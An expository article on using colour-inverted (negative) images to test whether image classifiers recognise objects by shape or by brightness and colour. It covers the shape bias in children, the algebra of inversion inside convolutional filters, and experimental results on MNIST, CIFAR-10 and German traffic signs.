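# Colour inversion as a test of what image classifiers have learned

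## What colour inversion is and what it is meant to test

Colour inversion is an operation on digital images that swaps light for dark and each hue for its opposite. Inverting a photograph of a German stop sign turns the red octagon cyan and the white lettering black, but leaves their shapes and positions unchanged. Most drivers could still identify the sign from the resulting negative image, but a computer program that recognises traffic signs may not. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, gave negatives of German traffic signs to ten people and to neural networks. The people, who had a chart of the possible signs, matched nearly all the negatives correctly. The networks had done about as well as the people on the ordinary photographs, but they got most of the negatives wrong. Researchers use gaps of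 this kind to investigate whether such a program has learned the outlines of things or the brightness and colour that usually come with them.

### Classifiers, test sets and negatives

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. For the German signs, the list has 43 labels. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds the products, which gives a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Later layers apply more filters to those maps, and the last layer produces a score for every label. The filters start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them over many passes through a training set of labelled images until the right labels score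 highest. Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly, on a test set kept out of training.

Keeping training and test images separate helps detect a network that has only memorised its training images. But if both sets come from the same source, the test doesn't show how well the network handles the different images it may meet in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained only on daytime images that then has to work at night.

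Engineers often try to prepare classifiers for such shifts through data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images under their original labels. Random horizontal flips are a standard example, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) applies during training but not testing. The alteration must leave the label correct, so flips are suitable for pictures of cats but not for keep-right signs, which become different signs when mirrored.

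The negative itself takes one line to define. A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. If X(i, n) is the value of pixel i in channel n, the negative X* has

X*(i, n) = 1 − X(i, n).

A strong red of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), which is cyan. White becomes black, and a mid-grey of 0.5 stays the same. A second inversion restores the original, since 1 − (1 − x) = x, so the negative contains all the information in the regular image. A classifier that fails on negatives is therefore not using that information correctly.

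A classifier uses cues, which are properties such as outline, texture, brightness or hue that help to pick out a label. A stop sign, for example, is octagonal, is red and has a word on it. Any one of these cues might be enough to label the training images correctly, and the test images too if they come from the same source. High accuracy on regular images therefore doesn't show which cue the classifier relies on.

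### Shape bias in children

The idea that shape should be the deciding cue comes from research on how children learn words. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to a puzzle posed by the philosopher W.V.O. Quine. A linguist in a foreign country hears a local say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit, and no single example can settle which. Children face the same problem with every new noun and solve it quickly, so psychologists proposed that they start with biases that rule out most of the possible meanings.

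Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested one such bias in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes how an experimenter put a small blue wooden U on the table, told a three-year-old "This is a dax", and brought out seven other toys that differed from it in size, material or shape. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012) describes the forced-choice version, in which the dax stayed in view and the participant chose which of two other objects was also a dax. Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all tended to extend the word to objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture was different. Earlier associations couldn't explain this tendency, called the shape bias, because both the word and the object were new to the participants.

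(Not every word learner has it. Van der Zee and colleagues ran a version of the task with Gable, a border collie who reliably knew the names of 43 toys. After ten minutes with a new toy he extended its name by size, and after 39 days he tended to go by texture. He is one dog, but he does show that learning object names is possible without a preference for shape.)

In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of research on the shape bias in children. They concede that the first experiment had too few participants and too little statistical power by present standards. But they regard the effect as robust because it kept turning up and because it is connected to things outside the laboratory: a child's vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does, and teaching young children the bias early speeds up their learning of nouns. The effect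 also varies with the details of the task. English-speaking children attend to the material if the experimenter says "some dax" instead of "a dax" and is referring to a non-solid substance.

The children's task makes light demands on vision. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the objects are simple and the shape match is exact, so the task mostly requires knowing to attend to shape. The bias also concerns a first guess about a new name. People recognise familiar things by many routes, and Kucker and colleagues mention a dog identified from a paw sticking out of a blanket. A classifier trained on thousands of stop signs is recognising something familiar, so applying the term "shape bias" to it stretches the meaning a little, even before the images are inverted.

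### The first tests on networks

Ritter and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, carried the children's task over to networks almost unchanged. They arranged photographs in triples: a probe, a shape match (same shape, different colour) and a colour match (same colour, different shape). One triple had a silver tuning fork as the probe, a black tuning fork as the shape match and a silver guitar capo as the colour match. The network was Inception, a convolutional network that had trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. For each of the three pictures they took the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the labels, and gave the probe the label of whichever match had the nearer list. The shape bias is then

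B = (probes that got the shape match's label) / (all probes),

so that 0.5 means no preference, anything above it a preference for shape, and anything below it a preference for colour.

The same network had a shape bias, B, of 0.68 on 150 images from Linda Smith's laboratory and 0.97 on 90 images that one member of the team collected from the web, so B depends heavily on the images used. Ritter and colleagues also trained fifteen copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting values. On the laboratory images, the copies had a mean B of 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.05, although their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly identical. B had no detectable correlation with accuracy across the copies, so networks that perform almost equally well on an ordinary test set can differ in which cue they favour.

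These results compare shape with colour and don't address texture. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) summarises the later finding, by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, that conventional convolutional networks strongly favour texture over shape. The two findings are compatible, since a network can favour shape over colour and texture over shape. Researchers are still measuring this balance. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shape bias of 0.34 for a baseline network and 0.85 for one whose training imitated how acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop in people.

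The main weakness of the triples is that there are few of them. The 150 psychology images make 50 triples, which show only ten sets of objects, each photographed on five backgrounds. Even if all 50 triples were independent, the standard error on a score of 0.68 would be √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50), or about 0.07. With only ten sets of objects, the real uncertainty is probably larger. Adding triples would mean more searching by hand, which took roughly two days for the 90 web images.

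Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a test that could run on whole datasets, and proposed accuracy on negative images as the measure of shape bias. Inverting an image takes one subtraction per value and requires no searching or new labelling. Each of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can be inverted, and with that many images the standard error on an accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Training images can be inverted too, so one can train a network on some negatives and test it on the rest. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) includes negatives among its robustness checks, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses a similar test, rotating the hue of ImageNet photographs step by step and recording the loss of accuracy.

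The larger scale came with a less direct comparison of shape and colour. In a triple, every picture is an ordinary photograph, and shape and colour compete directly for the label. A negative looks strange, and its colours usually don't suggest a rival label. The triples therefore measure which cue a network uses when it could use either, while accuracy on negatives measures whether it can still find the right label when brightness and colour are useless or misleading.

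### The inference and its two premises

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from a negative image to a claim about shape goes like this:

1. Inversion keeps every outline in place, and the correct label stays the same.
2. Inversion changes the brightness and colour of nearly every pixel.
3. So a classifier that goes by shape should be about as accurate on negatives as on regular images.
4. So if accuracy falls, the classifier was relying on intensity or colour.

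In their 2017 paper, Hosseini and colleagues illustrated recognition by shape with an octagon, an upside-down triangle and a diamond, drawn without the usual colours. None looks like a real German sign, but people can easily match each one to its sign because only one sign in the set has that shape.

A classifier that gives image X the label f(X) is polarity-invariant if f(X) = f(1 − X) for every image. Such a classifier must be equally accurate on regular images and their negatives when both are scored against the original labels. A fall in accuracy on the negatives therefore proves that the classifier is not polarity-invariant. Equal accuracy would not prove invariance, because the errors could fall on different images. Concluding that a classifier relies on intensity or colour rather than shape requires two further assumptions: that the label survives inversion, and that inversion changes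 nothing else that matters.

Whether an image keeps its label after inversion depends on the classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting input to label stays the same (P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X) but P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X)). The paper's example is a dog that sits on grass in the training images and wears a raincoat against a dark background in the test images, but is still a dog. In a semantic shift, the rule itself changes, or a class appears that the training never covered, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. The negative-image test assumes a covariate shift. But if the training set contains nothing like a negative, the training data alone can't determine what label a negative should have, so people have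 to judge. That judgement is easy for digits and traffic signs. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warned in 2017 that the label may not survive in a dataset like ImageNet, which has a very large number of closely related classes. Fruit is an obvious concern because, as Ritter and colleagues observe, colour often defines it. If the negative of a ripe fruit no longer counts as that fruit, a classifier is right to reject it.

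The premise that inversion changes nothing else relevant is harder to check. Inversion leaves an edge in place but reverses its contrast polarity, meaning which side is lighter. A filter that responds to a dark stroke on a light background carries information about shape, but inversion disrupts its response. A network built from such filters could therefore classify images by shape and still fail on inverted images.

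A rival explanation for the whole result is that the classifier fails because its training data contained nothing resembling a negative, whatever cue it relies on. The 2017 paper comes close to this explanation when it notes that test inputs can be very different from the training data and that the filters fixed in training may then be inadequate. A year later, the same team wrote that most possible images are random noise, which nobody expects a network to recognise, so there has to be some standard for which unfamiliar images it should handle. They chose human vision. People prefer to go by shape and can usually recognise a negative, so the team argued that a network should be able to as well. This is a reason to want networks to pass the test, but it doesn't explain why a particular network fails it. If a network has trained only on regular images, reliance on intensity and unfamiliarity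 with negatives both predict a fall in accuracy.

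## What inversion changes in an image and inside a network

To judge whether low accuracy on negatives is evidence against recognition by shape, we need to know how inversion changes the numbers a network receives. Most of these changes follow algebraically from the definition x → 1 − x.

### Pixels, edges and frequencies

Inverting a brick-red pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.8), a light blue. On the standard colour wheel, which puts red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, the hue moves from 10° to 190°. Every hue makes the same half turn, because inversion reverses the order of the three channels and preserves the gaps between them. With the common weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, the pixel's luminance rises from about 0.44 to 0.56. The weights add up to 1, so a luminance of Y always becomes 1 − Y.

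Shape depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, and inversion changes only the sign of these differences: (1 − x₁) − (1 − x₂) = −(x₁ − x₂). The gradient at each point is an arrow that points towards increasing brightness and is longer where the increase is steeper. Inversion reverses the arrow's direction but keeps its length, so a program that marks an edge wherever the gradient is long will draw the same outlines for an image and its negative.

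Inversion mirrors the histogram of pixel values about 0.5. The standard deviation stays the same, the mean m becomes 1 − m, and the skewness (a measure of how lopsided the histogram is) changes sign. A night scene with a few bright lamps becomes a bright scene with a few dark spots.

Inversion doesn't change contrast measured as a difference or a standard deviation. But vision scientists often measure contrast as the difference between two values divided by their sum, and inversion does change this ratio. A pixel of 0.1 next to one of 0.2 has a contrast of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. In the negative, the values are 0.9 and 0.8, and the contrast is 0.1/1.7, or 0.06.

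The Fourier transform gives another view. It writes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where their crests lie). Let F(k) be the transform of a one-channel image with N pixels at frequency k. Substituting 1 − x gives

F*(0) = N − F(0), and F*(k) = −F(k) for every other k.

Inverting an image can change the amplitude of its Fourier transform only at zero frequency, where the term is the sum of all the pixel values. At every other frequency the amplitude stays the same and the phase shifts by half a cycle, which swaps crests and troughs. These unchanged amplitudes capture much of what people call texture, such as the fineness and direction of the grain. A classifier that used only them would treat an image and its negative identically without using outlines. High accuracy on negatives therefore doesn't prove that a classifier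 prefers shape to texture.

### Splitting inversion into luminance and colour

Inversion changes brightness and hue together, but each change can also be made alone. Let x be any of a pixel's three channel values and Y the pixel's luminance. Then:

- x + (1 − 2Y) flips the luminance. It adds the same amount to all three channels, so the differences between them, and with them the hue, stay the same.
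- 2Y − x flips the colour. Each channel's distance from Y changes sign, while the luminance remains 2Y − Y = Y.

For the brick-red pixel, the luminance flip gives about (0.92, 0.42, 0.32), a pale red with a luminance of 0.56. The colour flip gives about (0.08, 0.58, 0.68), a darker blue with the original luminance of 0.44. Applying both flips, in either order, produces the full negative. If the luminance flip comes first, the luminance becomes 1 − Y, so the colour flip gives 2(1 − Y) − (x + 1 − 2Y) = 1 − x.

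Researchers can use this split to check which of the two changes lowers accuracy. The colour flip has no effect on a grey image, where all three channels equal Y. MNIST digits are grey, so inverting one reverses only its luminance.

The drawback of the two partial flips is that they can produce values outside the range 0 to 1, which a full negative never does. For example, pure red, (1, 0, 0), has a luminance of 0.299, and the luminance flip turns it into (1.402, 0.402, 0.402). An image file can't store 1.402, so software clips it to 1. This lowers the luminance from the intended 0.70 to about 0.58 and makes the colour less saturated. Strongly coloured images need checking for clipping before anyone interprets the results.

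### What happens to a filter

A first-layer filter with weights w gives a patch of pixel values x the response r = w·x + b, where w·x is the usual sum of products and b is a constant called the bias. Let S be the sum of the weights. On the negative, the response is

r* = w·(1 − x) + b = S − w·x + b = (S + 2b) − r.

The new response is a constant minus the old one. An edge detector's weights usually add up to about zero, because a uniform patch should produce no response. If S and b are both zero, then r* = −r.

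A change of sign can be harmful because most convolutional networks pass each response through a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero before later layers receive them. Suppose a filter has the weights (−1, +1) and lies across an edge with 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right. It responds with 0.7. On the negative, the pixels are 0.8 and 0.1, the response is −0.7, and the rectifier outputs zero. More generally, a filter can be active at the same place in an image and its negative only if r lies between 0 and S + 2b, where r is its response to the original image including the bias, S is the sum of its weights, and b is the bias. If S + 2b is zero or less, that never happens.

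The filter can still respond to the negative, because edges that ran from light to dark now run from dark to light. A pen stroke has one edge of each kind, so a filter that marks the left side of the stroke in the regular image will mark the right side in the negative, and its map shifts by the width of the stroke. This may be one reason networks can still recognise some negative digits.

Reversed contrast is in this respect very different from low contrast. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, altered the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by the formula

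x_c = (c/100)·x + (1 − c/100)/2,

with eleven contrast levels c from 1% to 100%. Lower values of c bring the image closer to uniform grey. Setting c to −100%, which lies outside their range, would give exactly 1 − x. Four of their eight networks kept most of their accuracy down to a contrast of about 40%, and one of the four, Inception-V3, did so down to 15%. The other four got worse quickly.

We can infer little about how a network handles negatives from its tolerance of low contrast. For a filter with S = 0 and b = 0, the response to x_c is c/100 times the response to x. A positive c below 100 makes the whole map fainter but keeps its pattern, whereas a negative c sets every active position to zero and activates the positions that had negative responses.

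Kuo (2016), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with A Mathematical Model*, tested the role of the sign using LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading characters. After training on regular MNIST digits, the network labelled 98.94% of the regular test digits correctly, but only 37.36% of their negatives. Kuo then changed the sign of every weight in the first layer and left the rest of the network alone. The modified network scored 98.94% on negatives and 37.36% on regular digits.

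Kuo also proved why the swap is exact. In the proof, the model subtracts the mean of the pixel values before filtering, which has the same effect as making S zero. Inversion then changes the sign of the filter's input, and the new weights change it back. (The formula for r* gives the remedy when S isn't zero: replace w with −w and also add S to the bias.)

The altered LeNet-5 is strong evidence against inferring shape bias directly from accuracy on negatives. Both versions of the network combine their first-layer maps in the same way, so if one recognises digits by the arrangement of their strokes, the other does too. But they get opposite results on the same test. The experiment doesn't establish that LeNet-5 recognises digits by shape.

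Kuo argues that a network should place a greyscale photograph of a white cat far from its negative, because one shows a white cat and the other a black one. The two images are strongly but negatively correlated, and rectification keeps them apart. Without it, a negative response multiplied by a negative weight in the next layer would look the same as a positive response multiplied by a positive weight. This is a good reason for early layers to keep track of polarity, but it is less clear that the final label should depend on it if the label is just "cat".

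### Why a linear classifier can't handle both

The simplest classifiers have no hidden layers. A linear classifier has one filter per class, each as large as the whole image, and it picks the class with the highest response. Its score for class k is s_k = w_k·x + b_k, so the filter formula gives the score on the negative as

s_k* = c_k − s_k, where c_k = S_k + 2b_k.

If the constants c_k are all equal, inversion reverses the ranking of the classes, so the class that came first comes last. If they are unequal, the reversal may not be exact, but at most one class can have both an image and its negative classified correctly.

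To prove this, suppose the classifier correctly assigns both an image x and its negative to class i. Then, for any other class j, s_i(x) > s_j(x) and c_i − s_i(x) > c_j − s_j(x). Adding the two inequalities gives c_i > c_j. If the classifier also correctly assigned some image of class j and its negative, the same steps would give c_j > c_i, a contradiction.

The midpoint between any image and its negative is the same uniform grey image, with every value at 0.5. If a linear classifier gives an image and its negative the same label, it must also give that label to everything on the straight line between them, including the grey image. The grey image has only one label, so that is the only label the classifier can give to both an image and its negative.

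Training on negatives can't remove this limit. If a training set has ten classes of equal size and includes the negative of every image, the classifier could get every image right in one class but at most half in each of the other nine. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed (1 + 9 × ½)/10, or 55%.

The usual training method should do far worse than that. Once each class includes its own negatives, every class has the same average image, a uniform grey. A softmax classifier (a linear classifier that converts its scores into probabilities) then has its lowest training loss when all the weights are zero, which means it ignores the picture. With zero weights, the gradient of the loss depends only on differences between the class averages, which are now zero, and the loss is convex, so no other weights can give a lower loss. Hosseini and colleagues measured 0% accuracy on MNIST negatives after regular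 training and about 15% on the training data when it included negatives.

Even small hidden layers remove the limit. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* used a related task, telling diagonal edges in random colours from random noise in patches of 5 × 5 pixels. A single linear unit can't do this because inversion reverses the difference between the two sides of an edge. A unit that responds strongly to one polarity therefore responds weakly to the other, and its response to noise falls in between. After 1,000 training updates, a single unit was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, while a small network with three hidden filters reached 99.9%.

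### Features that ignore polarity

Two rectified filters with opposite weights are enough to make a feature that ignores polarity. Write [r]₊ for the rectified response. If the weights add up to zero and there is no bias, one filter gives [r]₊ and its opposite gives [−r]₊. Adding them gives

[r]₊ + [−r]₊ = |r|.

Inversion replaces r with −r, which doesn't change the absolute value. If every filter in the first layer belongs to such a pair, the later layers receive the same input for an image and its negative. The network is then polarity-invariant whatever the later layers do, even if it was never trained on a negative.

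Trained networks contain pairs of filters that are nearly opposite. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, matched each first-layer filter of AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, with the filter most unlike it. Many had a near-opposite. The pattern was much weaker in deeper layers and absent in random filters. They argue that because a rectifier sets negative responses to zero, a network has to learn two filters to keep both the positive and negative responses.

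Invariance requires the next layer to treat the two polarities alike, as well as receive both. If it multiplies [r]₊ by u and [−r]₊ by v, inversion swaps the two responses, and the result stays the same for every r only if u = v. Some evidence comes from Shang and colleagues, who built networks in which each filter passes on [r]₊ and [−r]₊ as separate outputs (CReLU), and compared the weights that the next layer gave to the two. In the first layer of their ImageNet network, the average correlation was 0.37, where 1 would be full agreement, compared with 0.17 for outputs of unrelated filters. The network mostly learned to use the two polarities differently, although it could easily have pooled them.

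Discarding the sign in many layers makes a network less accurate. Shang and colleagues also trained networks with absolute values in place of the rectifier. With absolute values in the first four layers, the error on ImageNet was 41.1%, slightly better than the standard network's 41.8%, but with them in the first nine layers it rose to 43.3%. Using CReLU, which keeps the sign, in the first four layers gave an error of 39.8%, although that network also had somewhat more parameters than the standard one. Polarity invariance requires absolute values only in the first layer, so these figures don't suggest that it has to reduce accuracy much.

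A more direct measurement comes from *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, whose authors, Minh Le and Subhradeep Kayal, designed an edge unit for the first layer:

o = Σ_c α_c |w·(p_c − p̄_c)| + b.

Here p_c is a patch of colour channel c, p̄_c is its mean, and α_c is a positive weight for that channel. Subtracting the mean has the same effect as making the filter's weights sum to zero. The unit takes the absolute value separately in each channel, so a rise in red and a fall in blue can't cancel each other. All channels share the weights w, so the unit detects the same pattern in each.

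| Test | Standard first layer | Edge units |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, regular images | 82.8% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, negatives | 32.7% | 76.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, regular images | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, negatives | 11.6% | 42.5% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Replacing one layer removed nearly all of the accuracy loss on negatives, but it also lowered accuracy on regular images by 5 to 8 percentage points, because the replacement discards absolute colour as well as polarity.

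The results don't match the algebra exactly. On CIFAR-10, inversion changed the edge units' output by only about one part in ten million, which looks like rounding error, but accuracy still fell by 1.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the output changed by about 30%, although the formula predicts no change. Some other step, perhaps the preprocessing or the treatment of image borders, must have broken the symmetry.

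Before convolutional networks became dominant, engineers had to choose whether to distinguish dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones. SIFT, a method for finding matching points in two images, divides the area around each point into a 4 × 4 grid of cells. It sorts the gradients in each cell into eight directions over the full circle, which gives 128 numbers. These gradients are signed, so dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges go into different bins. HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients that Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced for detecting pedestrians, usually uses unsigned gradients, which treat directions 180° apart as the same. This suits pedestrians, who may wear light clothes against a dark wall or dark clothes against a light one. Without other preprocessing, unsigned HOG gives an image and its negative identical descriptions.

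SIFT fails on negatives because of how it orients patches. It finds its points at the maxima and minima of a zero-sum filter, and inversion only swaps maxima with minima, so the points stay where they were. But SIFT also rotates each patch to line up with its main gradient direction, which inversion turns by 180°, so the patch ends up upside down. The gradients keep their directions relative to the patch, but the descriptor's sixteen cells come out in reverse order. A full remedy has to treat opposite directions as equal both when orienting the patch and when filling the bins.

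In *Keypoint Descriptors for Matching Across Multiple Image Modalities and Non-linear Intensity Variations*, Kelman, Sofka and Stewart merged opposite directions in this way, which cut the 128 numbers to 64. They tested the merged version on 22 pairs of images from different sensors, medical scanners or lighting conditions. For one pair of brain scans made with different settings, the first correct match moved from 76th place in the ranking to 3rd. The merged version did better on difficult pairs but found fewer correct matches on easy ones, where the sign had been useful.

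Reversed gradients also occur outside the laboratory. Firmenich, Brown and Süsstrunk compared ordinary photographs with near-infrared photographs of the same scenes in *Multispectral Interest Points for RGB-NIR Image Registration*. Most of the reversals they saw were around foliage, while buildings and other man-made objects kept their polarity. Unsigned gradients improved matching there too, though the test covered only four scenes. Unlike inversion, this change of sensor reverses only some edges.

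### The same operation is a bigger change on MNIST

Networks rarely receive raw pixel values. The usual preprocessing subtracts the mean μ of the training set and divides by its standard deviation σ, so that a pixel enters the network as z = (x − μ)/σ. Substituting 1 − x gives

z* = −z + (1 − 2μ)/σ.

To the network, inversion is therefore a change of sign plus a constant offset. The offset would be zero if the average pixel were exactly mid-grey. With the constants that programmers commonly use for the two datasets, it comes to:

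| Dataset and channel | μ | σ | Offset (1 − 2μ)/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, red | 0.485 | 0.229 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, green | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | 0.84 |
| MNIST | 0.1307 | 0.3081 | 2.40 |

ImageNet photographs are close to mid-grey on average, so inversion mostly reverses the sign of the normalised inputs, with a moderate shift towards blue. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background that fills most of the image. Inversion changes the normalised background value from −0.42 to 2.82 and raises the average input by 2.4 standard deviations.

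On normalised input, a filter's response to a one-channel negative is 2b + dS − r, where r is its response to the original image, b is its bias, S is the sum of its weights and d is the offset that inversion adds to the input. The offset therefore shifts the response in proportion to S. It has no effect on an edge detector with S = 0. For a filter that measures brightness, with S = 1, it shifts the response by 0.13 to 0.84 on ImageNet, depending on the channel, and by 2.4 on MNIST.

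Inversion also changes the contrast at the image border. Many networks surround the input with zeros so that filters can reach its edge, and inversion doesn't change those zeros. The step from padding to background is 0.42 around a regular digit but 2.82 around a negative one, so the negative has a strong rectangular outline that isn't part of the digit.

Poor accuracy on MNIST negatives can thus come from reversed polarity, the large shift in brightness or this artificial frame. Subtracting each image's own mean, as Kuo's proof assumes, would remove the shift. If an image has pixel values x and mean m, its negative has mean 1 − m, and (1 − x) − (1 − m) = −(x − m). The two images would then differ only in sign, apart from any effect at the borders.

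## How trained classifiers perform on negative images

The algebra explains how inversion can mislead a network, but researchers have to measure how much accuracy a trained network loses. They train a network on regular images only, then compare its accuracy on regular test images with its accuracy on their negatives. Hosseini and colleagues ran this test on three datasets in 2017, with networks that are small by today's standards.

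### Digits, photographs and traffic signs

The researchers trained LeNet-5 on 50,000 MNIST digits. For CIFAR-10, they trained on 45,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, with classes such as bird, ship and truck. The German traffic sign dataset had 39,209 photographs for training and validation and 12,630 for testing, and they also made a greyscale copy of it. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, they used smaller versions of VGG, a family of networks that stacks many layers of 3 × 3 filters.

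| Network and test images | Regular | Negative | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% | 28% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST, with shifts and reflections in training | 99.25% | 12.38% | 3% |
| VGG with 5 layers, CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% | 42% |
| VGG with 6 layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.86% | 41.66% | 45% |
| VGG with 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 82.78% | 45.51% | 49% |
| VGG with 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 83.17% | 46.16% | 49% |
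| VGG with 9 layers, CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% | 51% |
| VGG with 8 layers, German signs in colour | 98.54% | 12.66% | 9% |
| VGG with 8 layers, German signs in grey | 98.12% | 12.29% | 9% |

The last column allows for lucky guesses. If a network scores a on regular images and a* on negatives, and guessing would score c, the share kept is (a* − c)/(a − c). For the ten-class datasets c is 10%. For the signs it is 3.76%, the figure that Hosseini and colleagues got from a random classifier. (Choosing evenly among 43 labels would give only 2.3%, so their classifier presumably guessed common signs more often.)

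LeNet-5 did well enough on the negative digits to show that it recognised some of them, but it gave the labels 4 and 6 too often.

The loss of accuracy was much larger on the signs, although people matched about 97% of the same kind of negatives. Converting the signs to grey before inverting them made almost no difference to the loss. Inverting a grey image reverses only its luminance, so reversing luminance is enough to cause nearly the whole loss on these signs. The colour network could still have failed for different reasons, but we don't need hue to explain the result.

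One reason may be that luminance helps tell German signs apart. Speed limits have dark numerals on a white disc, while signs that order drivers to turn have white arrows on a blue disc, which looks dark in greyscale. A network can narrow down the possible signs by checking whether the symbol is lighter or darker than its background, but inversion reverses the result.

Hosseini and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by the variety of colours within each class. Birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, so a network can't identify them by any single colour and becomes partly insensitive to colour. Photographs of the same traffic sign look much alike, so nothing in them would make a network insensitive to colour or any other feature.

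This explanation fits the results for photographs and signs, but it does not easily explain the MNIST result. MNIST digits are all light on black, so they vary less than the signs, yet LeNet-5 kept a larger share of its accuracy than the sign networks did. The datasets also differ in other ways that matter, such as how much inversion changes their average brightness. CIFAR-10's average red, green and blue values are usually given as about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45, so inversion hardly changes its average brightness, but it raises the average MNIST input by 2.4 standard deviations. A cleaner test would keep the classes fixed and vary only the number of colours in which each class appears.

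Depth seems to help. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose with each extra layer, and going from five layers to nine added 5.8 percentage points on regular images and 9.3 on negatives. The table has only one score per depth, and some of the steps are smaller than a point. But if depth made no difference, five scores would fall in this order only once in 120 times, so the trend is probably real. It is also modest, since the nine-layer network still scored 36 points lower on negatives than on regular images, compared with 40 points lower for the five-layer network.

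Hosseini and colleagues measured accuracy after every epoch, or full pass through the training set. Accuracy on negatives tended to fall as training went on, while accuracy on regular validation images stayed close to accuracy on regular test images throughout. An engineer who watches only the validation score would miss this decline. The reported accuracy on negatives therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

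### What shifts and reflections did to LeNet-5

The oddest result in the table is the drop from 34.65% to 12.38% when the training set also contained shifted and reflected digits. This surprised Hosseini and colleagues, so they repeated the experiment several times, with similar results. They concluded that such transformations make a network fit the training distribution even more closely, so any gain on the regular test set is misleading.

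The conclusion is reasonable. A shifted digit is still light on black, so the extra images add examples of only that polarity. However, if the enlarged training set also meant more weight updates, part of the fall could be the same decline that appeared over the epochs.

The result is awkward for anyone who treats accuracy on negatives as a measure of shape bias. A network that trains on shifted digits can't rely on particular pixels being light, so it has to pay more attention to how the strokes are arranged. That ought to make it more dependent on shape, if anything, yet its score on negatives fell almost to the level of guessing. (The reflections complicate matters, since a mirrored 2 isn't a normal 2.)

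Training on shifted digits did not raise LeNet-5's accuracy on negatives. This is evidence against the idea that the network got some negatives right mainly by treating them as slightly shifted digits. It might do so because inversion moves a filter's response from one side of a pen stroke to the other.

### The MNIST score is unstable

The 34.65% comes from the second version of the paper. The first version, *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2017), was much shorter and reported a far lower figure. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network with two convolutional layers and two further layers of 200 units, which scored 99.20% on regular MNIST test digits and 6.68% on negatives. For German signs, which they shrank to 28 × 28 grey pixels, the figures were 95.63% and 4.39%.

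The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the first used a different network and made its negatives from the training images rather than the test images. Negatives of training images might be easier to classify, since the network had already learned the right label for each original.

Hosseini and Poovendran described these scores as the level of random classification and suggested that networks may only memorise their inputs. The MNIST score doesn't really support the first claim. Random guessing on 50,000 images would score 10%, with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so 6.68% is far below chance. The network must have been systematically biased against the right answers, as one would expect if reversed edges activate filters that normally count as evidence for other digits.

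The memorisation claim is harder to dismiss. The network can't have stored only the training images, because it labelled thousands of new regular digits correctly, but Hosseini and Poovendran argue that it could have done this by matching each digit to similar training images. When test images come from the same source as the training images, most of them lie close to some training image of the same class, whereas a negative lies far from all of them. The later version of the paper replaces "random" with "significantly lower", which better fits the 34.65% accuracy it reports on negatives.

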